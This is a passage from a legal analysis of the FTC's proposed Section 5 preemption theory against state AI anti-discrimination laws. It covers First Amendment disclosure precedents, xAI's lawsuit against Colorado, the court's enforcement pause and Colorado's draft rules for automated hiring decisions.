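The Court refused to extend that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court found that the rule did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. It held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment.

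A disclosure about steering could resemble either case, depending on its wording. The hiring vendor's sentence about retraining its software states a fact about its own product, much like the lawyer's disclosure about court costs. But *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) quotes a passage in which the FTC wants the disclosure to "dispel the notion" that the system aims for "the best answer possible." To satisfy the FTC, a company that thinks its adjusted answers are better might have to disparage its own product and side with the government in a dispute about quality.

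Appeals courts have rejected some disclosure requirements of this kind. In 2015, one ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not make companies state that their products had not been found "conflict free," meaning free of minerals that finance war in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which the ACLU cites, another ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Both decisions help the FTC's critics, but neither disclosure was meant to correct misleading advertising, where the government has the most power to require disclosures.

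Truthly, a chatbot that discloses its Catholic worldview, also advertises that it "tells you the truth." Techdirt warns that the FTC might find that the slogan contradicts the disclosure. Such a finding seems unlikely, because people who choose a Catholic chatbot presumably want Catholic answers.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF suggest disclosures that would be easier to defend. The government might require companies to publish a model card, a standard summary of technical facts about a model. It might also require them to publish the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user types anything. The prompt already exists, so the company would not have to describe its own values. Executive Order 14319 already gives federal vendors this option.

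Publishing the prompt would reveal some steering, such as the 2025 change to Grok's instructions about South Africa. But a company can also steer a model through training, and changes made that way, such as the hiring vendor's retraining, would not appear in the prompt.

### Where the critics disagree about state laws

The Cato Institute praises the FTC for drawing attention to free speech problems in state AI laws. It argues that SB 26-189 prohibits certain outputs and would force companies to train their models differently or add caveats to their answers. xAI made related claims in its lawsuit against Colorado. But Cato's description does not fit SB 26-189 well, because the law dropped the 2024 Act's duty of care and excludes many general-purpose chatbots.

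The ACLU takes nearly the opposite view. It considers discrimination in hiring, lending or housing to be conduct, so a state can forbid it whether a person or a computer makes the decision. *Pittsburgh Press* supports the ACLU's position on hiring tools. Cato would have a stronger case against a state law that dictated how a company's chatbot discusses discrimination.

Purnell and Thierer agree with the FTC that Colorado has gone too far, but much of their complaint is economic. They cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI proposals, most of them in the states. They argue that companies generally can't build fifty versions of a model, so the strictest large state sets the rule for everyone. They want Congress to adopt a national framework and the FTC to act narrowly against state burdens on interstate commerce, without judging the content of AI output.

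They do not explain which power the FTC would use. Cato mentions the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even if Congress has not acted. A court could hear such a challenge without relying on any theory about the accuracy of AI outputs.

The FTC also makes a free speech argument against state laws. In a footnote that ICLE quotes, it writes that a law "restricting truthful speech" because the speech might lead someone else to discriminate would violate the First Amendment, but it sets the point aside as separate from its theory of deception. If an AI system's output is speech, the FTC's own regulation of that output also raises First Amendment questions.

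### Whether the FTC would only be enforcing promises

The FTC's strongest reply is that it would regulate differences between what a company promises and what it sells, not what a chatbot says. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial claims. In its announcement, the FTC says the steering it objects to may conflict with companies' "explicit and implicit representations."

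The Supreme Court has accepted this kind of reasoning even when a false claim accompanies protected speech. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers kept 85% of the money they raised while telling donors that a significant share would go to veterans. Asking for donations is protected speech, but the Court let Illinois sue for fraud. ICLE cites the same case for the Court's warning that the government can't avoid the First Amendment just by calling a case fraud. It also cites *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Court protected a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor. But the main opinion in *Alvarez* distinguished his lie from lies told to get money.

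The FTC can also police advertising when the product itself is speech. Szóka and colleagues discuss *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), a case against the publisher of a book about diabetes. The court declined to judge the book's medical theories but let the FTC challenge two claims in the advertising. One was that the book's method had "nothing to do with changing your diet," although part of it concerned diet. The other was that science had proved the method could reverse diabetes in 28 days, although there was no evidence that anyone had tested this.

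The FTC can sometimes police claims of objectivity without policing objectivity itself, although Szóka and colleagues conclude that it cannot. Suppose a company advertises that it never trains its chatbot to favor a political party, but its internal instructions tell engineers to favor one. The FTC could prove deception from those instructions without deciding which party was right or reading any of the chatbot's answers.

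This reasoning is harder to apply to a company that never promised neutrality. The First Amendment does not protect a misleading claim just because it is implied. Kraft advertised that each cheese slice contained five ounces of milk, and the FTC found that this falsely implied each slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. In 1992, an appeals court upheld the finding and rejected Kraft's argument that the First Amendment required the FTC to survey consumers first. But the implied claim was reasonably clear from the advertisements, and the calcium content was measurable.

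Neutrality has no comparable measure. In 2004, the advocacy group MoveOn asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced." Chairman Timothy Muris declined because the agency could not investigate the slogan "without evaluating the content of the news at issue." Szóka and colleagues give an older example, the *Encyclopedia Americana*, which in the 1920s promised to be free of political and religious bias. The FTC has sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices, but Szóka and colleagues say it has never policed encyclopedias for objectivity.

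Fox and the encyclopedia made express promises. If an AI company made none, the FTC would have to infer a promise of neutrality, decide what a neutral answer looks like, and judge whether the company had departed from it. Changing its advertising would not solve the company's problem. According to the ACLU, the FTC bases consumers' expectations partly on the "inherent value proposition" of AI systems, so a company would make the promise simply by selling one. It would then have to change its model or publish a disclaimer, and requiring either comes close to regulating the speech itself.

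The FTC's reply therefore covers implied promises about facts, but probably not a general implied promise of neutrality. A company would have a weak First Amendment defense if it secretly trained its chatbot to give wrong dates, but a strong one if it trained the chatbot to describe the New Deal more favorably and had never promised to be neutral.

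## The xAI lawsuit, the pause on enforcement and Colorado's draft rules

Commenters have raised the First Amendment against the FTC, and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has raised it in court against Colorado. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court in Denver (No. 1:26-cv-01515). xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asked the court to block the 2024 Act, which was due to take effect in less than twelve weeks. Colorado has since repealed that Act, but the case is still open and has delayed enforcement of SB 26-189.

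### xAI's claims

xAI brought six claims under four parts of the Constitution, according to the summary and docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Its main arguments were:

- The Act would violate the First Amendment by forcing xAI to alter Grok so that its answers reflected Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice.
- It would violate the Commerce Clause by regulating AI development in other states whenever a system affected a single Colorado resident. xAI has no offices in Colorado.
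- It was unconstitutionally vague, because it did not adequately define terms such as "historical discrimination."
- It would violate the Equal Protection Clause by favoring some kinds of discrimination. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination left out uses of AI intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

xAI did not claim that Section 5 preempts the Act, and the FTC published that theory only twelve weeks later. But the two arguments have a lot in common. xAI wrote that the Act "forces AI developers to distort their AI models" and to output ideology instead of truth. The FTC cites no company that Colorado would compel to change its outputs, and xAI is the nearest thing to an example.

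The xAI lawsuit is an awkward example for the FTC, though, because xAI objects to having to change Grok, not to having to hide the change. xAI also complains that the Act would have made it disclose too much, by requiring it to tell deployers and the public how it evaluated and reduced algorithmic discrimination. Publishing this information would have made it hard for a company to keep its adjustments secret.

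### The Justice Department's intervention

The Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side on April 24. Weiser did not oppose the motion, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. His ruling does not show what he thinks of the claims, because he had no real choice. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal protection case that its Attorney General certifies is of general public importance.

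The department focused on equal protection. It argued that the Act both compelled and permitted discrimination, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The argument that the Act compelled discrimination closely resembles the FTC's. The department wrote that some disparities are inevitable, and that companies facing liability would be "pressured to adjust their AI systems to eliminate the disparities." Fox News quotes a passage in which the government's lawyers accused Colorado of putting preferred demographic outcomes ahead of "accurate and merit-based outputs."

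The FTC objects to a company adjusting its software without saying so, while the Justice Department objects to the adjustment itself if the company makes it because of race or sex. A label beside every ranking could satisfy the FTC but would not satisfy the Justice Department.

The department's argument may also be too broad, because it could apply equally to Title VII, which gives employers the same reason to compare results by race and sex. In the 2024 Act, the department could object to two more specific provisions, the duty of care and the exception for diversity, but SB 26-189 has neither.

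### What the April 27 order pauses

Weiser had little reason to defend the 2024 Act. xAI's complaint quotes him as calling it "really problematic" in August 2025, and by April 2026 the legislature was expected to replace it. On April 24, xAI, Weiser and the Justice Department together asked the court to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed three days later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) has two main parts:

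1. The attorney general may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming motion for a preliminary injunction. Such an injunction would block the law while the case continues.
2. xAI must file that motion, and an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking."

The order also covers SB 26-189, because it extends to any law passed in the same legislative session to replace the 2024 Act. It protects every developer and deployer, including the hiring vendor and the employer in Denver, although Jenner & Block describes the agreement as covering enforcement against xAI.

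McDermott's account of the pause gives two conditions, the end of the rulemaking and a ruling on xAI's motion, but the court's order depends only on the ruling. The rulemaking condition comes from the parties' own motion. Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) quotes that motion as stating that the attorney general "does not intend to enforce" the law until the rulemaking is over. The court did not order Weiser to keep to that intention. In practice the difference is small, since xAI is likely to wait for the final rules before it files its motion.

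The order also protects companies more than McDermott's summary suggests, because the protection depends on when a violation occurs. Suppose the court denies the injunction on March 15, 2027. Even after the pause ended, the attorney general could not pursue the Denver employer for failing to notify applicants in February, but could pursue it for failing to notify them on March 30. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the order.

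But the order binds only the attorney general. SB 26-189 still takes effect on January 1, and a rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim under the older state statutes. Those claims create the pressure that worries the FTC, so the pause does little to relieve it.

### The case since the repeal

As of November 16, the docket showed only one new event since the April order, a lawyer's withdrawal in October. xAI had not asked for an injunction. It also had not amended its complaint, so it was still formally challenging a law that Colorado had repealed. Neither side had cited the FTC's proposed statement.

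The parties evidently think the 28 days start with the final rules, though the order's wording is slightly ambiguous. The 28 days could have run from the adoption of the replacement law on May 14, which would have made xAI's motion due on June 11, but xAI filed nothing then and the docket shows no objection.

An amended complaint would be the first good opportunity to put the FTC's theory before a judge. In it, xAI or the Justice Department could claim that Section 5 preempts § 6-1-1707. But xAI would first have to show that SB 26-189 applies to it. Its complaint called Grok a high-risk system because people can use it to screen resumes or speed up mortgage underwriting. To avoid the new law's exclusion for general-purpose chatbots, xAI may have to say that it sells Grok for hiring or lending, or at least allows customers to use it that way.

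xAI would also have to rewrite its original claims. Its equal protection claim relied heavily on the diversity exception, which no longer exists. If xAI dropped that claim, someone could question the Justice Department's right to remain in the case, since the department joined on the strength of it. The Commerce Clause claim could carry over more easily, but the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). It rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the pork came from other states.

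xAI's First Amendment claim would now have to focus on the documents and notices that SB 26-189 requires. The company lost a similar argument in March 2026, when a federal court refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals." A specific account of what Colorado would make xAI change or disclose might do better.

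xAI also failed to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, it lost in September mainly because it had waited almost three months to sue. That should not hurt it in Colorado, where the court set the timetable.

### Which tools the draft rules would cover

Weiser's office, the Colorado Department of Law, filed its draft rules on August 11. For many companies the most important question was when software "materially influences" a decision, because SB 26-189 applies only if it does. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the department asked the public to choose between two standards.

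Under Standard 1, a tool's output would fall outside the law only if its effect on the decision was "trifling, trivial, or incidental." Under Standard 2, the output could also fall outside the law if other, independent factors played a "significantly larger role." Under either standard, the department would presume that the output mattered if it concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen information, and the decision was consistent with it. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence.

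The Denver employer would have trouble rebutting it under either standard, because the software's cut-off alone decided who got an interview. If a recruiter had instead read all 1,000 applications and treated the score as one factor among several, Standard 1 would probably still cover the software. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the recruiter's reading mattered much more than the score.

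The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft on October 6, two weeks after its target date for revisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) supported this choice but opposed the presumption. He argued that even if a trained recruiter independently agreed with the software, the employer would still have to prove that the software had not influenced her. He is right about the burden, but the employer is the party with the records, and the interim draft lets it rely on them.

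Standard 2 slightly weakens the FTC's claim that Colorado presses developers to alter their outputs. It covers fewer tools, and it lets an employer reduce its risk of liability under § 6-1-1707 without changing the scores, by having a qualified person examine each application. The employer would still have to comply with the older discrimination laws.

### Notices and human review

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore the 2024 Act's requirement to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision. A company would have to state the reasons "with specificity," and citing its internal standards would not be enough. If a score was one of the principal reasons, the notice would have to give the score and identify the personal data behind it.

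A woman who scored 67 in the Denver example would therefore learn her score and what it was based on. If the lack of points for ice hockey was a principal reason for her rejection, the employer would have to tell her that too. An employer that could not accurately explain the reasons would break the rule.

This requirement could lead some vendors to switch to a simpler model that they can explain, even if it predicts slightly less well. That is the closest the draft comes to supporting the FTC's concern about accuracy. But the rule would not tell vendors to narrow gaps between groups. Federal credit law also already requires lenders to give specific reasons when they turn someone down, so the FTC would have difficulty objecting to Colorado's version alone.

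The draft also requires notices to be accurate and forbids any that are "unfair, deceptive, false, or misleading," which is close to the wording of Section 5. An employer therefore could not comply by misleading applicants about how the software was used. But the rule does not govern what vendors tell employers, which is mostly what the FTC's theory is about.

Ogletree Deakins reads the August draft as putting more weight on the human reviewer's independence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* adds that the draft covers who is qualified to do the review and what records employers must keep. Crenshaw thought the interim version was still more prescriptive than the statute. These provisions don't help the FTC, because human review doesn't change the model.

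### What developers would have to tell employers

The August draft would require a developer to give its customers a "meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of a tool's known limitations and risks. The developer could still withhold trade secrets, but would have to cite its legal authority for doing so and provide enough other information to meet the law's requirements.

One provision could help the FTC. A developer should, where appropriate, give employers the instructions they need to "instruct, control, modify, and adjust" the tool, including ways to reduce known risks. A gap between men and women could be one of those risks, so the department evidently expects some companies to adjust their software. But the employer would knowingly make the adjustment itself, using the vendor's instructions, so it would not be deceived.

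The department also asked whether developers should have to disclose if they had done any testing and, if so, how they did it and what they found. The draft's section on developers does not mention testing, although the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) lists it among the subjects that section covers. If the final rules cover testing, the vendor may have to show every customer the gap between men and women. Customers would then press it to narrow the gap, as the FTC fears. They would also be more likely to notice if a later version had different results.

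These provisions weaken the FTC's case for preemption because none of them requires a developer to change an output and most require companies to disclose more.

### The hearing and the dates ahead

The department held its hearing on October 26, the last day for comments. Technology, banking and other business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

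The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department kept the January 1 start date and wrote in a cover letter that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw objected that the letter does not bind the department and gives companies nothing definite to plan around. His objection to the letter is fair, but the April order does bind the department and gives companies some of the delay he asked for.

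The attorney general did not appear to have adopted final rules by early December. When the IAPP compared the Colorado and California requirements on November 20, it still treated January 1 as the start date. The court has no hearing scheduled, so the remaining timetable depends mostly on when the rules become final:

- **January 1, 2027:** SB 26-189 takes effect and, as Byte Back (2026) notes, applies to decisions made from that day. This is also the deadline for the attorney general's rules on notices and consumer rights.
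- **January 12, 2027:** Weiser's term ends. His successor is Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, who won the November election, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*.
- **28 days after the rules become final:** xAI must file its motion and any amended complaint. If the department adopts the rules on January 1, the deadline is January 29.
- **14 days after the court rules on the motion:** The order stops protecting companies from enforcement over new violations, unless the court has blocked the law.

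Griswold will automatically replace Weiser as the defendant because xAI sued him in his official capacity. The April order will bind her too, but the promise of lenient enforcement in the cover letter will not. If xAI or the Justice Department adds the FTC's preemption theory to the case, she will have to decide how to defend SB 26-189 against it.
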